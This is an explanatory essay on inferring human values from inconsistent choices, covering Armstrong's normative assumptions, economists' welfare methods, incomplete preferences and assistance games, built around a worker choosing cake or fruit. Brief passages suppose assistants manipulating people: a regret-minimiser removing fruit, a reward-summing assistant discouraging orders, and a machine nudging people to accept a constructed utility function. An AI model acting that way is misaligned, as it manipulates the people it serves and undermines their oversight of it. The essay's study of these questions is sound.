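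To learn more about the planner, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift they get. A person who says they are happy with the sword looks rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they tried to avoid it. This second decision also allows for planners that are rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them, or the reverse. These mixed planners take longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity counts against them, especially if the experiment is repeated in many variants. Simplicity doesn't help on its own, but it does once an assumption has fixed which gift the person wants.

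A commenter on the essay imagined someone who regrets every choice. In the gift example, this person says "unhappy" after getting the sword and also after getting the phone. If "unhappy" means that they would rather have had the other gift, the first remark requires α ≤ 0 and the second requires α ≥ 0, so α must be 0. A machine would infer that the person doesn't care which gift they get, although they may care a great deal and complain a lot.

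### What the evening remarks settle

If the worker's evening remarks are accurate, fruit has the higher utility and the seven cake days were mistakes. The worker would then be the weak-willed one who prefers fruit, not the forgetful one who prefers cake. The canteen manager's morning orders could not distinguish the two. An assistant that trusts the remarks orders fruit.

The remarks don't show how much better fruit is, since the worker could say the same whether the margin was 0.3 or 3. They may also be about the outcome rather than the decision. Someone who took cake and found it stale may wish they had taken fruit even if they didn't choose badly. Armstrong's follow-up essay, also called *Normative assumptions*, suggests that people come to see themselves as partly irrational when they regret the action itself, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?"

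The worker's verdict also depends on when they are asked. While eating the cake at noon, they might call it an excellent decision. By evening they can no longer see or smell it, so trusting the evening verdict over the one at noon means assuming that people judge dessert better from a distance. On the forgetful reading, that assumption is false. Treating the evening verdict as accurate therefore means rejecting the forgetful reading without giving an argument against it.

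Armstrong says the assumption that stated regret is correct is "kinda" right, because it depends on context. A person may be speaking privately, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the phone, or about some other gift altogether. The worker may be talking to a colleague who is on a diet. If the assumption holds only in some contexts, somebody has to describe them, and a long list of exceptions makes it hard again to tell values from complicated biases. Armstrong thinks the weaker assumption, that stated regret is often correct, is still somewhat useful.

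He also warns against using regret alone, because this could produce a machine that simply minimises regret. Such a canteen assistant might persuade the manager to stop serving fruit, so that the worker has nothing left to wish for.

### Questions about answers

If statements of regret are evidence, other statements could be too, and a machine could learn what people value from their answers to direct questions. But people lie, mislead and leave things out, and they have biased opinions of themselves. A developer might collect statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths and train the machine to discount similar ones, but the follow-up essay points out that each label is itself a statement. If the worker says "I want to eat less cake" and then "I meant that", a machine that discounts the first sentence has no obvious reason to accept the second. If a colleague supplies the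 label, the machine's assessment of the worker's honesty depends on the colleague's biases.

Questions of this kind can still refine the assumption about regret. People can say whether regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine, and a machine that accepts their answers will have fewer planner-reward pairs to consider. Armstrong judges the whole procedure by whether one would be comfortable treating its output as the definition of human values. He thinks it would have some use but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

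To improve on it, he asks how people recognise irrationality. Nobody is shocked when someone prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and the reverse at lunch. A change of preference looks irrational only when the reason for it seems irrelevant. Judging someone's rationality takes some logic, but mostly it takes a theory of which differences between situations don't matter.

Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of anchoring, each of which changes what a person will pay for the same product. In the first, the person hears a random number. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them. In the third, the seller does the same and the exchange is broadcast to the world. He would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between, although the behaviour is the same each time. His explanation is that people tell stories about themselves in which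 a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, are sources of genuine preference, while small isolated tendencies are quirks they could lose without becoming someone else.

The office worker's case then depends on whether seeing the cake is more like hearing a random number or more like being hungry. A worker who feels manipulated by the display would say it is more like hearing a random number, while one who loves food might say that seeing a good cake is an excellent reason to want it.

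Armstrong proposes that people first identify the emotions and stories they consider important and train an AI system to recognise them. The system should interpret what people say and ask its own questions only after this training. He concedes that the training labels would also be human answers, but he suspects that this order would be more stable than letting the system draw its own categories. He also accepts that different people and cultures would tell different stories and resolve their inconsistencies differently.

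### A short rule for finding a long reward function

Armstrong argues that a usable assumption doesn't have to be as complicated as human values themselves. He imagines a rule that takes an agent's source code and searches it for two parts. The first takes a history of events and outputs a number, and the second takes the first part and a history and outputs an action. The rule also searches for a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by running the second part on the first. If it finds all this, it returns the first part as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero.

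The rule could be short even if the reward function it found ran to millions of lines. It avoids the degenerate pairs because it uses the agent's code as well as its policy. No program can carry out this check on all possible code, but one could do it for many well-organised agents.

This rule would return zero if it were run on a human brain. Armstrong wants a more complicated version that works on people. It wouldn't need to work on anything else, so its designers could build in many assumptions about human psychology. The example shows that a rule can be much shorter than the values it extracts. It's unclear whether anyone can write such a rule for people, because a brain doesn't have neatly separated parts.

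### Armstrong's 2019 agenda

Two years after the essays on regret, Armstrong published a research agenda for building a person's utility function from small pieces. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI system would do most of the inference, while people would supply the assumptions, definitions and method of combining preferences.

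The pieces are partial preferences, which exist inside someone's mental model of a situation and compare two possibilities that differ in only one respect. "I wish I was rich" is one, and so is not wanting to go down an alley for fear of muggers. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, since nothing in the world requires this.

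At any moment, a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the AI system has to ask questions. But asking about a preference can create it, particularly if the question comes with a long and persuasive description. The agenda therefore restricts the system to "one-step hypotheticals", which a person can consider without moving far from their present state of mind. Answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, count for less.

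The system then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person has not considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower the weights of other preferences. A weak preference of this kind doesn't override a strong ordinary one.

Suppose the worker's preference for the taste of cake has a weight of 2 and their preference for the health benefits of fruit has a weight of 2.3, so fruit scores higher by 0.3. Now suppose the worker also wishes they fretted less about their health, and the system responds by lowering the health weight by a quarter, to 1.725. Cake then scores higher by 0.275. The procedure can represent both the evening remark and the worker's opinion of it, but its answer may depend on how much influence the opinion has over the remark.

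The agenda constructs a utility function for one person at roughly one moment, so a function constructed at noon may favour cake and one constructed in the evening may favour fruit. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the influence of passing urges, but Armstrong notes that it would also allow more time for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

The method corrects mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the system keeps the wish for happiness and respect and steers them away from that person. The method doesn't correct bad values, so a selfish or bigoted person gets a selfish or bigoted utility function.

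Some steps are far from ready. One commenter valued positive conscious experiences and asked how ordinary machine learning could extend that preference to every physical system that might have a mind. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belonged to the part of the agenda that connects mental concepts with the world. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

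If a machine tells people "this is what you really prefer", Armstrong expects most of them to answer "no!", partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He considers involving the person in constructing the utility function and even, if the result seems safe, letting the machine subtly nudge the person towards accepting it. A commenter replied that anyone who discovered the nudging would have more reason to rebel. This seems right, and nudging would also undermine the evidence, because the person's verdict can't serve as a check on the machine if the machine brought it about.

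Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would be very useful to other methods.

### Can a machine learn how people read each other?

Observers of Alice, the poker player, usually agree about what she wants because they share assumptions about people. Armstrong therefore suggested that a machine could extract the normative assumptions people already use on each other, so that nobody would have to work out the right ones from first principles. He described value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

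A commenter asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer values than to learn the values directly. Armstrong answered that the method of inference, once learned, would work for anyone, while learning one person's values wouldn't give us anyone else's. The commenter accepted that this might save computation but saw no conceptual progress. An observer's method of inference is also fallible. If I believe that you want cake but would conclude on reflection that you want fruit, a machine that copies my present method will get the wrong answer. To do better, it has to identify the mistakes in my method, which is the original problem with me in place of the office worker.

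Armstrong conceded that extracting these normative assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but he didn't think either was hopeless. The impossibility result concerns behaviour, whereas he wanted to examine how people represent situations in their heads and which situations they mark as better or worse.

The commenter replied that even a detailed picture of the brain would need interpreting. When one person thinks about another, their brain models the other person's likes and dislikes, and whoever interprets the picture has to distinguish these from the thinker's own. They must also decide whether reflexes express values. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that such measurements were impossible at the time and would be for at least ten years. Armstrong placed the neuroscience at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum. The commenter was still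 more optimistic about using neuroscience than about any other approach to value learning.

Because of this dispute, the shortcut has a more limited use. Agreement between observers is good evidence that they share an assumption, and a machine that learned that assumption would probably interpret Alice much as her friends do. But it would also overlook the same things they do, and it would have little evidence to go on where they disagree, as they might about the worker's dessert.

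### Economists and conflicting choices

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Their traditional answer was that people are better off with what they choose, but this fails when the choice depends on the time of day or on which option comes first on a form. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard but use only the choices that don't conflict. They say x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P\* y, if the person never picks y when x is available.

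An ancillary condition is anything that affects a choice but shouldn't affect the evaluation, such as the order of the options, the default or when the person decides. Suppose someone will pay up to $2 for a slice of cake after hearing a low random number and up to $3 after hearing a high one. At $1.50 they buy it either way, so buying is unambiguously better for them. At $3.50 they refuse either way. At $2.50 they buy only after hearing the high number, so the rule doesn't rank buying against refusing.

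Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* never ranks options in a circle, even when someone's pairwise choices form one, as long as the data include a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose a diner picks cake over fruit, fruit over yoghurt and yoghurt over cake, but takes cake when all three are available. Under P\*, cake beats fruit and fruit beats yoghurt, but neither cake nor yoghurt beats the other, because the diner has picked each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice.

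The office worker has sometimes picked cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so under this rule neither is unambiguously better. The worker's evening remarks don't settle the question, because they aren't choices.

One can get an answer by discarding some of the choices, which Bernheim and Rangel, writing about economic policy, call pruning. They describe someone who picks one option in advance and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because temptation was not yet at work. Others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and the same problem arises with the weak-willed and the forgetful worker. They prefer to keep both choices and accept the ambiguity unless somebody can give a good reason for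 dropping one.

Even the ambiguity depends on a prior judgement about what matters. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare and the time of choice as an ancillary condition. If the time counted as part of the dessert, cake at noon and fruit ordered at nine would be different goods, and the worker's choices wouldn't conflict. Armstrong's example of cereal and curry depends on the same kind of judgement.

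Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, infer more from conflicting choices by looking at many people. In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission, compared with 65 per cent when they have to opt out. Each customer sees only one version, so nobody knows which customers would have chosen differently under the other.

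Suppose that the company assigns the versions at random and that the default never puts anyone off. Then the 40 per cent who opt in would have given permission under either version, and the 35 per cent who opt out would have refused under either. Together they make up 75 per cent of customers, whose choices don't depend on the default. Among them, the share who prefer to give permission is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53.

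This relies on Goldin and Reck's consistency principle, that people who choose the same thing under every version prefer it. The other 25 per cent take whatever the default is, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. The share of all customers who prefer to give permission could therefore be anything from 40 to 65 per cent. If some customers also react against defaults, the range widens to 5 to 100 per cent.

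To narrow the range, researchers must assume something about how the undecided resemble the rest. They might assume that customers of the same age and education have the same preferences whether or not the default sways them. They might also vary something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, for example by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to a company pension plan and concluded that, under plausible assumptions, most employees preferred to be enrolled. Those likely to leave within two years were more often better off outside it.

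The office worker belongs with the 25 per cent, so the method could only estimate their preference from colleagues who order the same dessert at every hour, and those colleagues may be a poor guide to someone whose choice changes. The consistency principle also fails if the same bias is present under every version of the choice. If the manager tests whether diners prefer cake by moving it from the left of the counter to the right, someone who can't resist it will take it both times and count as truly wanting it. Goldin and Reck give the similar example of people who are present-biased whatever the default.

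### The rational person inside

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and argue that it relies on a strange picture of a human being, as a perfectly rational agent with settled preferences trapped inside a psychological shell of inattention, temptation and habit. Economists describe the shell in detail but take the agent's rationality for granted, without explaining the agent's psychology.

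The objection counts against reading the evening remarks as the worker's real preference for fruit, which the display overrode at lunchtime. Hunger, memory, mood and attention affect the worker in the evening too. If we removed all these influences, it isn't clear that any preference between cake and fruit would remain.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. The paper argues that purification needs only the structural notion, so it doesn't have to assume an inner agent who does the reasoning. For example, a diner with circular preferences has attitudes that don't fit together, regardless of how they reason.

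This is a reasonable answer to the psychological complaint, but it doesn't determine which attitude to give up. The worker could become coherent by eating fruit at lunch or by not complaining in the evening. An assistant that has to order dessert still needs a reason to prefer one change to the other.

### What a better-informed worker would want

The most ambitious version of the proposal replaces a person's actual verdicts with the ones they would reach under better conditions, which might include knowing all the relevant facts, imagining the consequences vividly, thinking calmly or having time to resolve their contradictions. Many people find this attractive as an account of what is valuable for someone, because it allows that a person can be wrong about what is valuable for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing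 that it is a robot without feelings. Another man, trapped by a boulder, can't bring himself to cut off his hand, although he would want to if he could think calmly.

When people are mistaken about how to get what they want, more information gives a clear answer. The man with the robot wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking the robot to the park doesn't achieve that. If the worker took cake because they believed it was sugar-free, correcting that belief would settle whether taking it was a mistake. But the worker may have all the relevant facts about the cake and still waver.

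Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea but worries that different ways of idealising the same person lead to different verdicts. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether their better-informed self has read it. A self who had read it would be grateful for the book, but the altruist regards it as brainwashing. The order in which someone reads, learns and experiences things could also affect the verdicts they reach.

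Even without such a book, a worker who vividly imagines the taste of the cake may want cake, while one who vividly imagines a heart attack may want fruit. Both have imagined something true. If the ideal worker must imagine everything vividly at once, they will hardly resemble the actual worker. Carlsmith gives an extreme example, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. He doesn't know whether this creature has discovered what he really values or has become someone else.

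People could choose their own method of idealisation, but they may be undecided about that too. Asking which method they would choose once idealised is circular, because the answer depends on the method used to idealise them. Almost any method can also pass that test. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into wanting nothing but paperclips, he would afterwards approve of the brainwashing, because it led him to pursue paperclips.

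The methods may still agree on a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can, so a plan that only those selves would like is probably a mistake for him. Where the ideal selves disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers whom he may follow or ignore. A commenter on his essay added that people with no firm opinions have little to lose by deferring to their ideal selves, but people with strong convictions could lose something they care about by trusting a procedure they barely understand.

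An assistant could use idealised verdicts in the same limited way. It can be confident that no well-informed version of the worker wants a dessert that will make them ill. But well-informed versions of the worker may well disagree about whether to have cake or fruit, and the assistant would need a further reason to favour one version over the others.

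## Whether a utility function is the right thing to infer

All the methods so far assign each outcome a number meant to represent how much a person wants it. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, such numbers can represent someone's preferences only if, among other things, the person can compare any two options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny that people can always do this. They also argue that people often construct a preference when they have to choose, and that preferences leave out much of what people value. If they are right, even a perfect model of the office worker's mistakes might not yield a utility function, because there may be no single function to recover.

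### Two careers and a pay rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a well-known example from Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, slightly higher pay would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to. The legal career is therefore neither better than the musical one, nor worse, nor equally good.

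Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a person has a preferential gap between two options when they neither prefer one nor are indifferent, and cite experiments in which people showed incomplete preferences. A utility function cannot represent such gaps because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. Some think one career is better, or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be comparable without being better, worse or equal, and calls this relation "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse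 than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

The dispute matters for value learning. If the person is merely ignorant, a true utility function may exist, and learning more about the two careers could help find it. If "better" is vague, several functions are equally acceptable and someone has to pick one. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, no single function describes them correctly. People may hesitate in much the same way in all these cases, so their choices are poor evidence of which case applies.

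### Whether a gap is irrational

One argument for completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences can cost them money. Suppose a graduate is offered the legal job with the pay rise. She swaps it for the musical job, which is no worse, and then swaps that for the legal job without the rise, which is no worse than the musical job. She ends up with an offer of the same legal job at lower pay.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid legal job, she would refuse the worse-paid one. This rule makes her choices depend on past offers as well as present ones, so an assistant acting for her would have to keep track of past offers. That seems a small burden, and the reply weakens the claim that any rational agent must have a utility function.

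### Fitting a single score anyway

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a rational person who has two utilities and has to choose between options that she can't compare. She weighs one utility against the other, but the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. The chance that she picks x over y is then roughly

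Φ( [w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's advantages over y on the first and second utilities, w is the average weight on the first, and τ is the typical variation in that weight. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and large positive numbers into nearly 100 per cent.

Suppose law beats music by 3 on income and loses by 3 on enjoyment, and the pay rise adds 0.1 to income. The middle column below gives the graduate's choices when w is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. The last column gives the predictions of the Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons.

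| Choice | How often she picks the first | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Law with the rise, or music | 53% | 70% |
| Music, or law without the rise | 50% | 67% |
| Law with the rise, or law without it | 100% | 83% |

The fitted scores are 0.87 for law with the rise, 0 for music and −0.71 for law without the rise. An assistant that maximises them will recommend music until the law firm adds the small rise, and then law. But the rise changed how often the graduate chose law over music by only three percentage points. More data would not help, because no set of scores can match all three rows. Scores that matched the first two rows would imply that she picks law with the rise over law without it only 53 per cent of the time, but she always does.

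An algorithm that assumes a single utility function treats some of the graduate's choices as errors, and finds more errors when her values conflict, even though she never picks an option that is worse on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues show that this misreading can affect whether an assistant leaves decisions to people. In their model, an assistant can act at once, do nothing or hand the decision back. An assistant that is certain of its estimate and treats the graduate as error-prone never hands the decision back. If the assistant allows for incomparable options and the graduate is rational, handing the decision back is never clearly worse than the alternatives.

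### Letting people decline to rank

A more direct remedy is to let people say that they can't rank two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each option has a separate utility for each of d objectives. As in the Boltzmann formula, the probability of an answer grows exponentially with its score, and the score of "incomparable" is

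γ·√d·std(δ) + β.

Here δ lists one option's advantage over the other on each objective, std(δ) is the standard deviation of those advantages, and γ and β describe how readily the judge gives this answer. For law and music the advantages are 3 and −3, which are far apart, so the score is high. For the two legal jobs they are 0.1 and 0, so the score is much lower. With one objective and only the first two answers, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

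Even with these extra answers, an algorithm can't fully recover the separate utilities. With two objectives, it can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers. The answers do determine the sum of the utilities, but that sum is again a single score. Drago and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are.

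They acknowledge that people may also answer "incomparable" because the question is ambiguous or they lack information, but their model treats the answer as a sign of conflicting objectives. This is a normative assumption about the judge. A graduate who can't compare law with another career may need more information because she doesn't know what lawyers do all day, or she may know both careers well and still be torn after hearing everything an assistant could tell her.

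### Preferences that people construct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference ranks options without including the reasons for the ranking. They propose modelling a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options using concepts such as health, beauty or honesty, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. In the canteen, the worker might rate cake the same for taste and health at nine o'clock as at noon but weigh those ratings differently. In that case the worker constructs a preference on each occasion, and neither preference has to be a distorted version of the other.

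The other options on offer can also affect what someone prefers. Under the Boltzmann formula, adding yoghurt to the counter never changes how often a diner takes cake relative to fruit. *Rational inference of relative preferences* (2012) cites studies in which people's preferences shifted systematically when only the set of options changed. It explains this by treating desirability as a comparison among the available options. It also works out the conditions under which someone who judges this way behaves exactly like someone with a fixed utility function. So a utility function can sometimes describe people's choices well even though they construct their preferences.

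Leaving out the reasons is a bigger problem when an assistant faces a new situation. If a user prefers one answer because it is honest, a score records that it was better but gives little guidance on what honesty requires elsewhere. A step-by-step reward function also can't represent the wish to keep a promise unless each state's description includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can, but such functions are flexible enough to fit any behaviour, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair does.

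### Values that change with the context

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), an essay by Joel Saarinen, argues that there is no fixed set of human values for a machine to discover. Any general rule may overlook a detail that changes the answer. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but probably not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. When a commenter pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning already allows for human error, Saarinen asked whether it still assumes one ultimate reward function behind the errors, and the standard models do.

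The party example shows that short rules fail, but it is weak evidence against utility functions, because a function can give different numbers to leaving different parties. A better example is someone who values the same outcome differently at different times without being mistaken either time, as the office worker might at noon and in the evening.

One approach that Saarinen reviews addresses this case directly. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people decide by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In Saarinen's example, someone can save either 15 or 10 per cent of their income for retirement.

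| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Equal weights | Half the weight on the future self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |

The person saves 10 per cent if they weight their selves equally, and 15 per cent if they give their future self more weight. Pettigrew suggests giving past selves more weight if they made larger sacrifices, and future selves more weight if they share more of the present self's beliefs and hopes.

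This method does not assume that values are fixed, but it still produces a utility function. It also requires the weights and a common scale for the different selves, neither of which can be learned by observing the person's choices. Saarinen worries that nothing in the method restricts what a future self may value, so a self who becomes authoritarian would still count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding up selves in this way ignores the practical unity of a person.

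Another option is to use a separate reward function for each context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for systems with a limited scope, but they see a danger if an assistant adds up its rewards across contexts. Suppose a canteen assistant earns 2 points for satisfying a craving at the counter and 1 for filling a morning order correctly. It would then have a reason to discourage morning orders. They suggest giving the assistant itself incomplete preferences, so that it ranks outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but doesn't rank one sequence against another. They admit it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

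### What a single number is still good for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, though critics of utility functions, accept them for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The Google Maps study is a good example of this limited use. A utility function is also far more compact than a list of every comparison someone might make. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, however, argues that advanced AI systems should not have a utility function, citing impossibility theorems in ethics that arise from objectives nobody can reduce to one another.

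A single number may not work even for a narrow task, as the office worker's dessert shows. Its success depends on whether the person is willing to trade one value against another in that setting.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx gives a different reply. He argues that human values have a rational structure, which allows a machine to infer some of them from others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never met the cousin, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as their health. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

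V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to expected value through another outcome xᵢ.

He applies this to Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine only to avoid the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The vaccine is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A simple utility function records the 6 but not the reason for it, so an assistant that relied on the number might keep arranging vaccinations after she became immune. An assistant that knew the reason would stop, and could predict that she would value other ways of avoiding the flu.

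This partly answers the objection that people construct their preferences. If people construct preferences from more basic values in a regular way, a machine can predict preferences they have not formed yet. But it doesn't help with the two careers, since knowing why the graduate values income and music doesn't reveal how much of one she would give up for the other.

The method also needs normative assumptions. It assumes that people derive some of their values from other values fairly rationally, and it needs some way to tell which values are basic. Miriam, for example, might have got vaccinated to please her mother. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is almost harmless. It could help them smoke, or serve the preference they would have if they knew the risks.

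### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system learn the norms that suit its role instead of treating a person's preferences as the final target. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant. It wouldn't presume to know what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it would provide information without trying to settle the matter. It would let people's values change but not manipulate them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others. It would explain to the graduate what each career involves and leave the decision to her.

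They point out that developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on comparisons. The judges usually say which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally enjoy. On this view, the labels are evidence about a standard for assistants, and a single score can reasonably summarize them within that role.

Somebody has to choose the standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate it. This requires deciding beforehand who has a stake and what to do if they can't agree. The assistant also needs to distinguish acceptable influence on someone's values from manipulation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede is difficult. And it needs to recognise hard choices without treating so many as hard that it is of little use, or so few that it makes decisions it should have left to the person.

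A good assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so it would face the same questions about error. To respect the office worker's values, it needs some view of whether the noon choice or the evening remark expresses them. Leaving the decision to the worker isn't neutral, because if the assistant declines to order dessert at nine in the morning, the worker will choose at the counter, where they usually take cake.

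## Why choosing the assumption is part of stating the problem

"Find out what the office worker wants" is not yet a problem that a machine can solve. Its designers must first specify five things:

- the data, for example ten lunches at the counter and ten orders placed at nine in the morning
- the candidate utility functions
- the human model, which gives the probability of the data under each candidate
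- the prior, which gives the probability of each candidate before any data arrive
- the measure of success, which scores whatever the assistant then orders.

Bayes' rule turns the first four into a conclusion:

P(u | D) = P(D | u) · P(u) / Σ P(D | u′) · P(u′).

Here D is the data, u is one candidate, and the sum runs over every candidate u′. The likelihood, P(D | u), comes entirely from the human model.

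Suppose a designer wants the likelihood of seven cake lunches and three fruit lunches, in a particular order, if fruit is better by 1.39. A worker who follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1 would produce that record about once in 150,000 attempts, or about once in 450 if seeing the cake also adds 2.23 to its appeal. The probability is 0 for a worker who always takes the better dessert, and 1 for a worker whose planner outputs exactly this record whatever the rewards. The likelihood can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann call it undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the planners.

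### Two teams with the same data

Two hypothetical teams receive the same records, which show cake chosen on seven days out of ten at the counter and fruit chosen on eight mornings out of ten. Both teams consider the same two hypotheses, that cake is better by 0.85 or that fruit is better by 1.39, and give them equal prior probability. The teams differ only in their models of how people choose.

| | Team A | Team B |
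|---|---|---|
| Where the worker chooses by utility, with some noise | In the morning | At the counter |
| Systematic error | Seeing the cake adds 2.23 to its appeal | Forgetting the taste takes 2.23 off its appeal |
| Favoured candidate | Fruit, by 1.39 | Cake, by 0.85 |
| How much more probable it makes the data than the other candidate does | 7,500 times | 4,100 times |
| Its probability after the data | 99.99% | 99.98% |
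| Predicted share of cake at the counter | 70% | 70% |
| Predicted share of cake in the morning | 20% | 20% |

The two teams reach opposite conclusions, and each is almost certain of its own. They are solving different problems, although both would describe their work as learning the worker's preference from twenty choices. Neither team has made a calculation error or needs more data.

A third team that can't decide might give the two human models equal probability. However long it watches the worker, its probabilities for cake and fruit will stay at about 50 per cent. If it maximises expected utility, it orders fruit, because half of 1.39 is more than half of 0.85. But that comparison assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing in both models, so even an undecided team has to assume something about the worker.

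The measure of success also depends on the human model. An assistant that orders fruit every day has no performance regret by Team A's standard but loses 0.85 a day by Team B's.

### The human's decision rule in an assistance game

Assistance games make the human model an explicit part of the problem. A person and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ (theta) that only the person knows. The person's policy, π_H(a | s, θ), gives the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a in state s. When the person acts, the assistant multiplies its probability for each goal by π_H(a | s, θ) and rescales the results to add up to one.

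*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the assistant learns depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it sees. Suppose the assistant asks a worker about dessert and the worker doesn't answer. Silence is strong evidence that they want cake if they speak up only when they want fruit, but it is no evidence if they never answer anyone before ten o'clock.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2020 result by Rohin Shah and others: if the person's policy, or decision rule, is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard problem in which a single agent plans with incomplete information. The person's policy becomes part of the environment, so a different policy gives the assistant a different environment to plan in.

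Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight such rules, or human models, in the building game Minecraft. Their assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Two of the models were based on the assumption that players pursue their goal almost optimally. On their own, they finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42 per cent. Three models that imitated recorded players predicted individual moves best, but they finished at most 18 per cent because their small errors accumulated. The other three combined imitation with planning and came close to the human pace. The researchers trained their final assistant with one of these, although it predicted moves slightly less well than the best imitation model. Players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and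 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert.

The researchers could score all this because each player saw the goal house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. A block outside the blueprint was a mistake, regardless of how the player felt about it. The office worker's lunch has no such predefined goal, so in an assistance game about dessert, someone has to decide which of the worker's actions express θ and which are errors.

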